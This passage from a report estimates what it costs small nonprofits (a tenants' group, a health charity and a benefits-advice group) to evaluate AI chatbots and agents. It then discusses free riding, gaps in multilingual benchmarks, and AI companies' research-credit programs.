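The charity serves speakers of a language that has few published tests. It wants to know which of five models gives health advice that those speakers can understand and use. It asks each model the same 500 questions once and collects 2,500 answers. Two native speakers rate every answer, and clinicians check 250 of them for medical errors. Four models run through APIs, and the fifth is an open-weight model on a rented processor. The charity doesn't use a model to judge the answers, because model judges are least reliable in languages like this one.

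| Case B | Low | Middle | High | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API answers | $2 | $126 | $504 | Prices sourced; length assumed |
| Rented processor and results page | $125 | $150 | $300 | $2.50 an hour sourced; hours and $100 page assumed |
| Writing questions | $55 | $2,500 | $5,590 | Pay sourced; 20 minutes per question assumed in middle and high |
| 5,000 native-speaker ratings | $1,099 | $6,250 | $13,975 | Pay sourced; five minutes per rating assumed in middle and high |
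| Clinicians | $625 | $2,338 | $4,675 | Middle and high wage sourced; low wage and all times assumed |
| Coordination | $495 | $2,683 | $5,366 | Pay and low overhead rate sourced; hours assumed |
| Cash, first round | $2,401 | $14,047 | $30,410 | |
| Cash, later round | $2,338 | $10,706 | $23,255 | |
| Donated hours, first round | 42 ($1,518) | 78 ($2,819) | 150 ($5,421) | Hours assumed; value sourced |
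| Donated hours, later round | 15 ($542) | 30 ($1,084) | 60 ($2,168) | Hours assumed; value sourced |

Most of the difference between the columns comes from where the reviewers live. The low column uses the Indian pilot's rates of 10 rupees per question and 20 per rating, plus Karya's 30% share for coordination and an assumed clinician wage of $30 an hour. In the middle column, question writers and native speakers earn $15 an hour, the rate that researchers aimed to pay crowd workers in 2023. In the high column, they earn the average US wage, and clinicians spend ten minutes on each answer instead of five. A charity serving a refugee community in Chicago can't use the low column's rates, because the charity's reviewers live in the US, where the law sets a minimum wage.

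The native speakers' ratings are the largest cost in all three columns. At five minutes each, 5,000 ratings take 417 hours, so four reviewers would each spend more than 100 hours reading medical advice. The charity could have a second person rate only a fifth of the answers, cutting the ratings to 3,000 and saving $2,500 in the middle budget, and still learn how often its reviewers disagree.

In later rounds the charity saves money on questions and coordination but must pay for all the ratings again, so its cost falls by only 24%, compared with 37% for the tenants' group.

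The test measures what native speakers think of the answers more precisely than whether the advice is correct. If reviewers are satisfied with 80% of a model's answers to the 500 questions, the margin of error is 3.5 points. The clinicians see only 50 answers from each model, so if they judge 90% medically sound, the margin is about 8 points. The charity could report with some confidence which model people found clearest, but should be much more careful about publishing a rate of medical errors.

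The budget also assumes that the clinicians read the language. If they don't, somebody has to translate the 250 answers. At an assumed 375 words per answer and 10 cents per word, translation would cost $9,375, more than any other line in the middle budget. Machine translation would be far cheaper, but it might correct or introduce the mistakes that the clinicians are looking for.

In the middle column, renting a processor for 20 hours costs $50. Most of those hours are for installing and testing the model. The difficulty is finding somebody who can install it. The donated hours include 40 for a volunteer or university partner to install the model, run the harness and analyze the results.

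### Case C: a benefits-advice group tests form-filling agents

This group is considering three agents that could fill in benefit claims for its clients. It writes 50 tasks, each with an invented claimant and a correctly completed form. Every agent attempts every task eight times, for a total of 1,200 runs. The group needs a safe copy of the government website, because the agents might submit false claims on the real one. Software compares the completed forms with the correct ones, and advisers read 100 transcripts, which record each step an agent took.

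| Case C | Low | Middle | High | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent runs | $240 | $2,700 | $6,552 | Measured costs from similar tasks |
| Judge calls on transcripts | $0 | $92 | $924 | Prices sourced; length assumed |
| Safe copy of the website | $0 | $3,600 | $9,600 | Assumed: 60 or 160 hours at $60 |
| Writing tasks | $1,677 | $3,354 | $6,708 | Pay sourced; one, two or four hours each assumed |
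| Reading 100 transcripts | $839 | $1,677 | $6,708 | Pay sourced; 15, 30 or 120 minutes each assumed |
| Cash, first round | $2,756 | $11,423 | $30,492 | |
| Cash, later round | $1,414 | $5,860 | $17,446 | |
| Donated hours, first round | 80 ($2,891) | 64 ($2,313) | 120 ($4,337) | Hours assumed; value sourced |
| Donated hours, later round | 22 ($795) | 23 ($831) | 45 ($1,626) | Hours assumed; value sourced |

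The three columns use costs of 20 cents, $2.25 and $5.46 per case from BABA-Bench, the test built on patients' cases. Filling in a benefits form might take more or fewer steps than those cases, so the group should try a few tasks before it commits to 1,200 runs.

A worked example from Anthropic suggests a lower figure. In it, a one-hour coding session on Claude Opus 5.5 costs 58 cents, including 8 cents for running time. At that rate, 1,200 runs would cost about $700. But the example uses only 50,000 input tokens, and an agent on a website would probably need far more. Anthropic's browser tool alone adds about 6,600 input tokens to each request, or about 460,000 over 70 steps, not counting screenshots. Without caching, those tokens would cost $1.85 per run, or roughly $2,200 for all 1,200 runs. Caching would cut that to about 12 cents per run, or $150 in total, so a group that pays for this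 test should ask whoever sets up the software whether caching is on.

The safe copy of the website is the largest and least certain cost in the middle and high columns. A coding agent could probably write much of it, which would lower the cost, but an adviser would still have to confirm that the copy has the right questions and rejects the same mistakes as the original. In the low column, a volunteer builds the copy in 40 hours, and writing the tasks becomes the largest cost.

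In a later round, when the group already has the website and tasks, the 1,200 runs are the largest expense in the middle column, at 46% of the cash. This is the only one of the three cases in which paying for models is ever the main expense.

Reading the transcripts can be expensive too, because a record of 35,000 tokens is about 26,000 words and takes nearly two hours to read in full. The middle column allows 30 minutes, which is enough to check the important steps, such as whether the agent asked the claimant's permission before submitting the form.

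Running each task eight times instead of three adds little precision to the average score, but it helps the group find unreliable behavior. If an agent fails a given task one time in ten, the chance of seeing at least one failure is 27% with three runs and 57% with eight. Cutting the runs from eight to three would save about $1,745 in the middle budget, including the judge calls. The group could make that cut if an adviser will check every form before it is sent, but should keep the eight runs if clients will use the agent alone.

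### What happens when the inputs change

The table applies four changes to the middle budgets, one at a time. The first three changes are for a first round, and the last is for a full year.

| Cash | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $2,405 | $14,047 | $11,423 |
| Model prices halve | $2,328 | $13,984 | $10,027 |
| Wages double | $4,655 | $27,818 | $20,054 |
| Weaker standard | $703 | $3,627 | $8,155 |
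| First round and three retests in a year | $6,920 | $46,165 | $29,003 |

A 50% cut in model prices is a realistic assumption, since OpenAI listed GPT-6 Sol in October 2026 at half the price of GPT-5.6 Sol. Such a cut would reduce the tenants' group's cash cost by only 3% and the health charity's by less than 1%. Both could save nearly as much now by sending their requests in batches. The benefits-advice group would save 12% from the price cut, but it may not be able to use the batch discount because Anthropic doesn't offer it on its managed agent sessions.

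Doubling wages nearly doubles the cash cost for the tenants' group and the health charity, and raises it by 76% for the benefits-advice group. The effect on the tenants' group would be larger if it paid its volunteers.

Under the weaker standard, each group wants only to choose a product and doesn't plan to publish a failure rate. The tenants' group uses 134 questions and one run, and the lawyer reads 90 answers without checking the volunteers' drafts. The health charity also uses 134 questions. Most answers are rated once, 100 are rated twice, and a clinician checks 50. These changes cut both budgets by more than 70%. The benefits-advice group runs each task twice and reads 30 transcripts, but saves only 29% because it still needs the website and the 50 tasks.

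New releases can make retesting necessary several times a year. OpenAI's October price list included GPT-6.1 Sol, and by November OpenAI was also selling GPT-6.2 Sol at the same price. A full retest every quarter roughly triples the health charity's yearly cost, but the charity can avoid most of the increase by retesting only models that have changed. If only one of its five models has changed, ratings and clinicians cost about $1,700 in that round instead of $8,600. The same reviewers should do the new ratings, or at least rate some old answers again, because a stricter reviewer could make an unchanged model look worse.

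The tenants' group could spend less by rerunning its questions and judge model for $155 and calling the lawyer only if a score changes by more than the margin of error. This would catch most large changes, but it could miss a new kind of mistake that the judge model doesn't detect, so the lawyer should still check a sample once a year.

### How the budgets compare with what small nonprofits spend

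*The 'invisible majority'* (Sato, 2025) uses tax data to show that nearly 60% of American charitable nonprofits have yearly budgets below $50,000. These organizations can file a short form that gives little more than a name and address, so the data provide an upper limit on their budgets but no average.

British regulators collect fuller accounts. According to the Charity Commission's *Annual Return 2024 analysis report* (2026), 65,868 charities in England and Wales had incomes below £100,000 in 2024. They spent £2.28 billion, an average of about £34,700 each. SCVO's *Small Charities in Scotland 2026* (2026) counts just under 18,000 Scottish charities below the same income limit. They spent £437 million in 2025, or about £24,300 each.

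The table shows first-round cash in the middle budgets as a share of a year's spending, at an exchange rate of $1.30 to the pound. The budgets mostly use American wages, so the British comparisons are rough.

| Small nonprofits | Yearly spending | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, very small | Under $50,000 | Over 5% | Over 28% | Over 23% |
| Scotland, income under £100,000 | $31,600 on average | 8% | 44% | 36% |
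| England and Wales, income under £100,000 | $45,100 on average | 5% | 31% | 25% |
| England and Wales, income £100,000 to £250,000 | $211,000 on average | 1% | 7% | 5% |

With quarterly retests, the health charity's test would cost slightly more than the average English or Welsh charity in the under-£100,000 group spends on everything. Many of these charities spend much less than that average. The 9,101 with incomes below £10,000 spent about £5,100 each, so one round of the cheapest of the three tests would take more than a third of that.

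Few small charities have spare cash for a new expense. Among English and Welsh charities with incomes of £100,000 or less, 41% spent more than they received in 2024. Foundation grants rarely cover the shortfall in the United States, where Sato found that 22% of very small nonprofits received at least one between 2019 and 2023, compared with 72% of other nonprofits.

Larger community organizations could afford the tests more easily. For one with a budget of $500,000, a first round of any of the three tests would cost less than 3% of its yearly spending. Most American nonprofits are smaller than that, though sources differ on the share. Nonprofit Impact Matters' *Downloadable Charts & Figures* puts it at 88%, while Forvis Mazars' *2026 State of the Nonprofit Sector* (2026) puts it at 72.7%. The first figure is based on spending and the second on gross receipts, and they may also cover different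 sets of organizations.

For the tenants' group, the main barrier is time. A very small nonprofit might raise $2,400, but it would also need 146 hours of volunteer time. SCVO reports that 52% of small Scottish charities named volunteer shortages among their main challenges in autumn 2025. These charities employed just over 5,250 people in total, fewer than one for every three charities, so in most of them a volunteer who may already be running the advice line would have to write the questions.

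The health charity's main barrier is reviewers' pay, which no discount from an AI company would reduce. The benefits-advice group first has to find the skills and money to build a realistic test. If it succeeds, the cost of running the agents could limit how often it can repeat the test.

### The cheapest test still worth running

A tenants' group that can't afford any of this could still learn something useful by asking two chatbots 30 questions. The design below is an estimate based on the same assumptions as Case A.

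| Step | Work |
|---|---|
| Choose 30 real inquiries, remove personal details and draft correct answers | 10 hours |
| Have a lawyer check the 30 draft answers | 1.5 hours, $135 |
| Type each question once into the two apps that tenants use | 3 hours |
| Have an experienced adviser grade all 60 answers | 5 hours |
| Have a second person grade 20 of them | 2 hours |
| Record the dates, versions and mistakes | 2 hours |

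The total is $135 in cash and 22 donated hours, worth about $795. The group needs no API account, harness or judge model, and it tests the same product tenants use.

This test is mainly meant to find common, serious mistakes. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice on 10% of such questions, a random sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one example. If the rate is 5%, the chance is 79%. The group can warn its members about any mistakes it finds and send the saved answers to the company.

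The group can't declare a chatbot safe based on 30 answers. Even if none of them contain dangerous errors, the true rate could be as high as 11%. If six are dangerous, the true rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 37%, which is too wide a range for the group to publish a failure rate. Five questions would be too few even for reassurance, since a chatbot that passed all five could still fail 43% of the time.

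A thirty-question test can show which of two chatbots is better only when one is much better. If their results differ on nine questions, one chatbot would have to win at least eight of them before luck became an unlikely explanation. The test also can't compare results for tenants who speak different languages or detect a small change after an update.

The health charity could run a similar test of two models. Two native speakers would rate the 60 answers for about $150 at $15 an hour, and a doctor would read all of them for about $560. The doctor's share is larger than in the full test because 60 answers are too few to sample from.

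The benefits-advice group can avoid building a website by giving one agent a blank copy of the form as a document. Ten tasks with three runs each would cost about $990 at the middle rates, including two hours to write each task and 15 minutes to check each completed form. This would show whether the agent puts the right facts in the right boxes, but not whether it can use the real website or will stop before pressing "submit". An adviser would still have to check and submit every form.

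## How costs affect whose values are measured

If only well-funded organizations can afford credible tests, AI companies may improve their models by those organizations' standards and nobody else's. The argument runs in four steps:

1. The cost of testing keeps small groups from doing it.
2. The organizations that can pay test what matters to them.
3. Developers improve what somebody measures.
4. So the values of small groups go unmeasured, and AI systems serve those groups badly.

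"Values" here means the standards by which a group judges an answer.

### Cost per head and free riding

A $10,000 test costs $20 per person for a community of 500 and a fifth of a cent per person for a population of five million. The number of people that real organizations serve varies by about as much. Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Nonprofits Are Embracing AI but Many Struggle to Find Funding* reports on a survey of "AI-powered" nonprofits, in which the smallest served a median of just under 2,000 people and those with budgets above $5 million served a median of 7 million. The same test would cost about $5 per person served at the small nonprofits and a seventh of a cent at the large ones.

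A test can be worth buying even if it costs a lot per person. A $10,000 test for a community of 500 would pay for itself if it saved ten people from losing $1,000 each. But somebody would have to collect $20 from each of the 500 in advance, for a benefit that most would never notice. A company with five million customers can pay for the test without collecting the money first.

Economists have studied a similar problem in radio, where much of the cost of a station doesn't depend on how many people listen. *Preference Externalities* (Waldfogel, 1999) found that more stations aimed at Black listeners opened where the Black population was larger, while a larger white population had no effect or possibly a negative one. *Fixed Costs and the Product Market Treatment of Preference Minorities* (Berry, Eizenberg and Waldfogel, 2014) estimated that the market in effect gave white listeners' satisfaction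 two to three times as much weight as Black listeners', and non-Hispanic listeners' satisfaction 1.5 to two times as much as Hispanic listeners'. Waldfogel expected satellite and internet technology to help small groups by joining them into larger markets. Communities can share tests in the same way. Somali speakers in London and Minneapolis could use many of the same health questions, though not the same questions about housing law.

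Sharing creates another problem, because a group can use published results without having paid for them. Suppose 20 tenants' groups would each gain $1,000 from a $10,000 test. Together they would gain twice the cost of the test, but no group would pay for it alone. If all 20 split the bill, each pays $500 and ends up $500 better off. A group that refuses to pay while the others go ahead ends up $1,000 better off, but if every group waits for the others, nobody runs the test.

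Fifteen of the groups could still go ahead without the other five, each paying $667 and gaining $333. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* points out, such a subgroup faces the same problem. Each of the 15 would rather be one of the five, and they can't punish the five by canceling the test without losing their own benefit.

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, express the problem as a formula. They model benchmarks, the public tests that people use to compare AI systems. It is worth improving a benchmark until the next improvement costs as much as it is worth to everyone. A private producer receives only a fraction of that value, α, and stops sooner:

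Best for everyone: stop when V = C

Best for the producer: stop when α × V = C

Here *V* is the value of the next improvement to everyone, and *C* is its cost. Suppose 100 more questions would cost the housing charity $1,100 and be worth $5,000 to all tenants' groups together, but the charity would receive only a tenth of that value, or $500. Because that is less than the cost, the charity doesn't write the questions. Esposito and Zhang focus mainly on tests hard enough to separate the best models, which they expect to become more expensive as models improve. The charity can avoid most of that increase, because its questions have to be realistic but not especially hard.

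Groups are most tempted to free ride on a test that many of them can use. A test written for one estate or one dialect attracts few free riders, but the group that needs it has nobody to share the cost with. A large organization can avoid both problems by paying for a test alone, and it will then choose the questions.

### Money and expertise

Some tests are too expensive for small groups to run. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the cost of running benchmarks was rising even as inference became cheaper, because people wanted better models, which are larger and reason at greater length. One team spent $5,000 testing GPT-4 on very long texts, and one software-repair test cost thousands of dollars to run on some models. But ordinary questions are far cheaper. The study of emotional stories used more than 16,000 calls, which cost $5.35 in total, so the price of computing can't explain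 why a tenants' group has never put 100 questions to a chatbot.

Daniel, Ibañez and colleagues (2026), in *On the missing benchmarks layer and a potential solution*, blame the shortage of tests on a lack of expertise. They argue that writing a test takes four skills that one person rarely has: knowledge of the subject, machine-learning engineering, statistics and software operations. A doctor in Mexico may know what an AI system should extract from a health record but be unable to write the scoring program. In their view, no amount of money or computing will produce enough tests while such experts are unable to contribute. They propose LatamBoard, a shared website for Latin American tests.

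They give no measurements to support this, and the claim is probably too strong, because a charity with $10,000 could hire a statistician for a few days. In two of the three worked budgets, most of the cash went to skilled or paid people, so expertise is largely a cost. Money helps less when almost no one has the needed skills, such as a clinician's training combined with fluency in a language with a few thousand speakers.

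Many nonprofits lack these skills. Mansfield (2026), who edits the website Nonprofit Tech for Good, cites a 2025 report in which 60% of nonprofits said they had no in-house expertise to assess AI tools and only 4% had a budget for AI training. In the Chronicle of Philanthropy's survey, 84% of AI-powered nonprofits named funding for "systems, tools, and talent" as their greatest need, which includes both money and expertise.

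Other groups may never have thought of testing. According to The NonProfit Times' *Nonprofits Embrace AI, But Little To Show For It So Far*, most nonprofits judge AI's effect on their work by anecdote, and only a few track the time it saves. Tracking time costs almost nothing, so a lack of money can't fully explain why so few do it. The finding concerns AI's effect on an organization's work, not whether a chatbot's answers are correct.

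Cost keeps small groups from testing. For question-and-answer tests, this is mostly because skilled people's time is expensive and scarce. Groups that want to test agents must also pay a lot to run the models.

### What developers and researchers choose to test

Developers publish little about the social effects of their models. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers released with new models and 248 later sources, most of them from third parties. It scored the reporting on seven topics, including bias, sensitive content, privacy and unequal performance across groups. A topic scored 0 if the report didn't mention it, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for results with little explanation of the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the evaluation. Developers averaged 0.77 and third parties 2.64.

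The real gap is probably smaller, because Reuel and colleagues found outside papers by searching for each topic. Those papers were almost certain to discuss it, while a developer's report scored zero on every topic it omitted. The scores measure how much detail the evaluators gave, so a poor test described in detail can still score well.

The developers' average score for bias fell from 1.5 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025, then rose to 1.09 in the next quarter. The 2022 score covers only four models and the final score covers 11, so a few releases could account for much of the change. But the decline also appears within individual companies. Meta, for example, reported bias tests in detail for its early Llama models and only vaguely for its latest release in the study.

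Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people who work for developers. One said of bias that "it's not a priority right now" and mentioned the political climate. The same person said that companies test very heavily for sensitive content such as hate speech, and another explained that companies worry about their reputations. Evaluations often happen only when they help to sell the product, affect business measures or satisfy a regulator. Ten interviews is a small sample, but they support the claim that developers test what matters to them.

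Universities, nonprofits and other third parties already cover bias better than developers do, and they have tested things that companies preferred to leave alone. This is an objection to the argument from cost. However, they focus on popular models, with most evaluations covering American models and the next largest number covering Chinese ones. This helps a charity whose clients use ChatGPT but does little for people who rely on a small model built for their own language.

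General tests of bias may also miss what a particular group needs to know. CIP gives the example of domestic violence support networks in Mexico, which want to know whether a chatbot can sustain trauma-informed counseling in Spanish, something even a thorough study of gender stereotypes wouldn't show.

If economic value alone decided what researchers test, they would pay more attention to managers. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, compared 43 agent benchmarks with 1,016 American occupations. The tasks were concentrated in computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of US employment:

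| Field | Share of work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal work | 70% | 0.3% |

Researchers rarely test agents on management, even though it is among the most economically valuable fields. They also neglect low-paid work such as personal care. Wang and colleagues conclude that benchmark makers mostly choose convenient tasks, with clear instructions and answers that are easy to check.

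How convenient something is to test depends partly on cost. A program can check whether code works, but a person has to judge legal advice. Researchers may therefore neglect tenants' questions because the answers are expensive to grade, not because tenants are poor. The claim that organizations test what matters to them fits developers well but explains only part of what researchers do.

### Languages and countries

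The strongest evidence that some groups go unmeasured comes from surveys of the languages used in tests. *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (Wu, Wang et al., 2025) reviewed 2,024 papers published between 2021 and 2024 by institutions in 148 countries. English was the most common language even though the review excluded tests that were only in English. China, India, Germany, the UK and the US together produced at least 40% of the tests.

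Benchmark makers also relied on text that was easy to get. News supplied 17% of the material and social media 13.3%, compared with 4.5% for health and 3.8% for law. Wu and colleagues estimate that these benchmarks cost more than $11 million in total, assuming an average of 10 cents per example. A question written by a housing adviser costs about $11, more than 100 times that average, so filling the gaps in law and health would cost far more per question.

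Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026), in *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, examined 51 recent benchmarks, which contain 242 datasets in 219 languages. For the ten languages with the most digital resources, the datasets covered a median of 14 of the 15 kinds of task. For the 160 languages with the fewest, they typically covered one to three, often translation or sorting text by sentiment. Only about 25 pairings of a dataset with a language tested safety, almost all in better-resourced languages. A health charity that works in a small language will therefore find almost no published evidence on whether chatbots are safe in that language.

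More than half of these entries (56%) were translations from English, and 36% were written in the language itself. Wu and colleagues, by contrast, found that 61.4% of benchmarks were not translated. Part of the difference is probably because a test translated into 50 languages counts once in their survey and 50 times in the newer one.

Small markets don't always get the worst tests. Sub-Saharan Africa had the highest share of material written in the local language, thanks to projects such as MasakhaNER and IrokoBench, while tests for Europe and East Asia relied most on translation. Organized researchers can evidently overcome some of the cost barrier, but they haven't done so everywhere. Uppadhyay and colleagues found little or nothing for Oceania and South America.

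### Whether developers act on the results

The clearest evidence that developers improve what others measure comes from face-analysis software. *Saving Face* (2020) examined commercial systems after researchers had publicly audited how well they classified people's gender. Updated versions from Amazon and Microsoft had smaller differences between demographic groups on gender classification than on other tasks. Public testing apparently led to improvement only on the task the auditors had chosen. Similarly, if the housing charity published a test of a chatbot's answers about eviction notices, the AI company might correct those answers but leave the chatbot's advice about deposits as bad as before.

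Much of the other support for this step is assertion or theory. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) states that benchmarks "define engineering targets", but people introducing a benchmark have reason to believe in its influence. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, offer a plausible mechanism. Training data are expensive, and buying data about other regions won't raise a model's scores on tests of mostly Western knowledge, so the biased tests make leaving those regions out look sensible to the company.

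Developers rarely report results on tests that communities have built. Uppadhyay and colleagues checked 23 model releases from 2024 to 2026. In 35% of them, the developer reported no multilingual test. Almost none included results on tests written in local languages, such as AfroBench and IrokoBench, and only four included safety results in several languages. Companies may use community tests privately, but the public record suggests that writing a good test isn't enough to get a developer's attention.

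India is an exception, but it is also a large market. When Anthropic opened its Bengaluru office, it called India the second-largest market for its Claude chatbot. It also announced that it was building tests on farming, law and other local subjects with Karya, CIP and Indian nonprofits, and that the work would inform future models. OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* describes a test the company wrote on subjects from food to law in Indian languages, with rubrics and ideal answers that reflect what experts expect. Both projects spread their cost over a large population, so a community of 50,000 speakers can't expect the same treatment.

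The Indian projects don't yet prove that community tests improve models. Anthropic's announcement is a statement of intent, and the improvements it reports in Indian languages came from an earlier effort to collect better training data.

A small group can sometimes get an AI's error corrected without persuading the developer to act. Google's search system may have corrected its false summary about asylum seekers simply because it found Giles Peaker's post. Publishing a clear, correct answer could be a cheap way to fix a single error in chatbots that search the web.

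A charity with its own chatbot can also use a test to improve the chatbot directly. Daniel and colleagues describe programs called optimizers, which try many versions of a chatbot's instructions and keep those that score best. Optimizers don't retrain the model, but they need a test to score the versions. As with a tuned judge model, the charity should check the result on questions the optimizer hasn't used.

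Developers seem to respond to tests that are prominent or concern a large market, but the evidence that they respond to small communities' tests is much weaker.

### Whose values a community test represents

If the developer of ChatGPT adopted the housing charity's test, the questions would come from tenants who had contacted the charity, and the charity's advisers would have largely decided the rubric. Tenants who never ask for help might want something different, and tenants also disagree about things like tone and length, so one organization can't represent them all. The charity can reduce this problem by recruiting reviewers from outside its client list, reporting disagreements instead of averaging them out, and publishing who wrote and graded the test. Only eight of the 51 benchmarks that Uppadhyay and colleagues examined gave any background on the people who labeled the data.

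Paying more community members to take part may not give them more influence. Branford and Kraft draw on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who distinguished between being shut out of an activity and taking part without any authority over its terms. Reviewers who apply a company's rubric have no such authority. Branford and Kraft warn that companies may include marginalized groups mainly to raise scores or reach new customers, while ignoring what those groups consider a good answer. Community members must be able to change the rubric for a test to measure their values.

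A cheap test can also misrepresent the people it is meant to serve. Wu and colleagues compared benchmark results with human judgments of the same models. For Chinese, results from a test written for local users had a correlation of 0.68 with those judgments, compared with 0.47 and 0.49 for two translated English tests. Correlations were higher for math and science tests, at 0.70 to 0.85 across several languages. Translation may therefore be a reasonable way to save money on algebra questions, but not on questions that depend on local life.

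Another risk with old public tests is that models may have seen the questions in training. Uppadhyay and colleagues checked for this by comparing models' results on the original questions with their results on nine paraphrased versions. On PAWS-X, an older test, they found signs of prior exposure in 67.9% of the combinations of model and language. On five newer tests the figure was below 5%, which is no more than chance would produce at their threshold. The method is less reliable in smaller languages, where the paraphrases may be poor. If models have memorized the only test in a language, the only published score for that language will be misleadingly high. This could be worse than no score, because developers could cite it and funders might see no need for another test.

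AI systems may serve a group well even if nobody has measured its standards. Wu and colleagues found that chatbot users in six major languages wanted much the same things, with writing help first, followed by commonsense reasoning and programming. Improvements in those skills probably help many people whose communities have never run a test. But people with the same needs may still judge answers differently, and Samiksha's community reviewers ranked models differently than the judge models did. The argument from cost therefore supports only the conclusion that small groups' standards often go unmeasured, especially in small languages and on subjects that need human graders. How badly AI systems serve those groups remains largely unknown.

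## Free credits from AI companies

OpenAI and Anthropic each give some researchers about $1,000 in API credits. That is more than the tenants' group or the health charity in the worked budgets would spend on running models, but the credits would save them little because most of their cash goes to paying people. The benefits-advice group could save more if it qualified.

### OpenAI's Researcher Access Program

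According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, researchers can apply for up to $1,000 in credits and spend them on any publicly available OpenAI model within 12 months. Applicants must belong to a university, another research organization or a nonprofit that does research, and live in a country where OpenAI offers its API. OpenAI doesn't extend expired credits or transfer them when a researcher changes institution, but a group that runs out can apply again. OpenAI was still taking applications in August 2026.

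OpenAI reviews applications in March, June, September and December, then takes four to six weeks to issue credits. A group that just misses a review could wait about four and a half months, or nearly five and a half if that review came early in its month and the next came late. By then, OpenAI may have released a successor to the model the group planned to test, though the group could spend the credits on the new one.

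OpenAI accepts nonprofits for "research activities (not operational support)" but doesn't explain how it distinguishes the two. Running the housing charity's own chatbot would clearly be operational support. Testing the chatbot before launch is harder to classify. The charity would have a better case if it studied a question other organizations want answered, such as how often chatbots give tenants outdated legal information, and planned to publish its method and results.

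The subject of the research also matters, as OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program application* lists areas of interest that include fairness in "specific, deployed contexts" and better performance in languages with little digital text. The health charity's test fits this list well. The tenants' group might fail because OpenAI checks that applicants and their institutions are legitimate, and an informal group may have no legal status. A law school could apply on the group's behalf, but the credits would go into the law school's account.

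### Anthropic, Google and other companies

The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, compares the safety practices of nine AI companies, including their support for outside researchers. It reports that Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program usually gives $1,000 in credits and occasionally more. The program supports work on AI safety and alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) that Anthropic considers a high priority.

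Anthropic seems to have had researchers in mind when it offered free credits. In 2024, it asked applicants for the name of their research institution, a Google Scholar profile if they had one, and links to their most relevant alignment research. A housing charity could argue that dangerous advice to tenants is a safety problem, but a housing adviser would have had little to put on the form.

The institute lists a Google DeepMind safety research fund that gives out $5 million to $15 million a year and is open to nonprofits. This entry relies on a third-party grants directory. The fund's priorities are technical, such as testing models for dangerous capabilities. Google's free API tier is open to far more people, but a charity that used it would give Google its test questions.

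The institute found no grant program for outside safety research at Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba or Mistral. Several of these companies release open-weight models, which a group can run without anyone's approval if it has the hardware.

### Larger programs for scientists

Companies give scientists much more. In July 2026, Anthropic offered up to $20,000 in credits over six months through its AI for Science program, mainly for biology and life sciences. In August, it raised the maximum to $50,000 per project, opened the program to more fields and invited any researcher to apply. It also offered 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions to labs led by a principal investigator or someone of similar rank.

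SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI opens new ChatGPT for Academic Researchers program to 100,000 scientists* (2026) describes a similar offer, part of a $250 million initiative. The program began with 10,000 users at a limited number of universities. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) says it is aimed at mathematics and science, not at people who study AI itself. Many AI researchers want access to training data and to model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. A tenants' group doesn't need either, but it is no more likely to qualify for the program.

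These programs give credits for scientific research that uses AI, whereas a community evaluation studies the AI itself. Small size alone doesn't rule a group out. Anthropic lists the Violet Research Institute, a small nonprofit that studies extremely rare genetic diseases, among the organizations using Claude for research. The health charity might qualify if it worked with a university and presented its test as medical research, since Anthropic's July list of fields included medicine and computer science. It would be much harder to make a case for a comparison of chatbots for tenants.

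Residency rules could exclude some language communities. Under the science program's official rules, Anthropic doesn't accept legal residents of 12 countries and territories, including Myanmar, Sudan and Iran. This rules out speakers of Burmese minority languages who still live in Myanmar, though those living in Thailand could apply.

### What credits leave unpaid

One company's credits don't pay for its rivals' models. The estimates below apply to the middle budgets for a first round. They assume that every company's model costs the same to run and that one donor's model does all the automatic grading.

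| | Saving with one company's credits | Share of cash budget | Saving if every company gave credits | Share of cash budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A: tenants' group | $64 | 3% | $155 | 6% |
| Case B: health charity | $32 | 0.2% | $126 | 1% |
| Case C: benefits-advice group | $992 | 9% | $2,792 | 24% |

Applying takes time too. At the average US wage, $64 pays for less than two hours of work, so an application that took an afternoon would cost the tenants' group more than it saved. The benefits-advice group would use almost all of a $1,000 award in one round, but it has a weaker claim to be doing research because it is choosing a product for its clients. The health charity's project suits OpenAI's program best, but credits would save it the least money.

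Credits can't pay reviewers or experts, but they could indirectly replace some staff time. For example, the benefits-advice group could use some of its credits to have a coding agent build part of its safe copy of the government website.

API credits also don't cover the apps that clients use. OpenAI gives nonprofits a discount on ChatGPT Business and Enterprise subscriptions, but most tenants won't have those plans. The OpenAI Foundation has a separate fund for local nonprofits that work with their communities on AI, but the foundation's *Committing to communities* gave July 15, 2026 as the deadline for that year's applications.

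Free credits may also influence how a group designs its test. If OpenAI's models are free, a charity will be tempted to use one as the judge for every chatbot, including OpenAI's own. Evidence that judge models favor their own answers is mixed, but a middling judge costs the tenants' group only $18, so the group should use one from a company whose chatbot isn't in the test.

### Who pays for evaluations now

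Companies already do most of the testing they report. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, examined 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the documents that developers publish about new models, and identified who ran each evaluation and who funded the evaluator. Of these evaluations, 68% were internal, which leaves about 166 external ones, or roughly two per system card.

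A mapping of outside evaluators and their funding found that the same few evaluators appeared in different companies' system cards, and that some received money from developers whose models they helped evaluate. A small group of foundations, companies and governments supplied most of the visible funding, which was more concentrated than expected by chance. The mapping includes only funding that evaluators and funders disclosed, so it may have missed some company money. It also covers only tests that developers chose to cite, so it would probably leave out a tenants' group's test.

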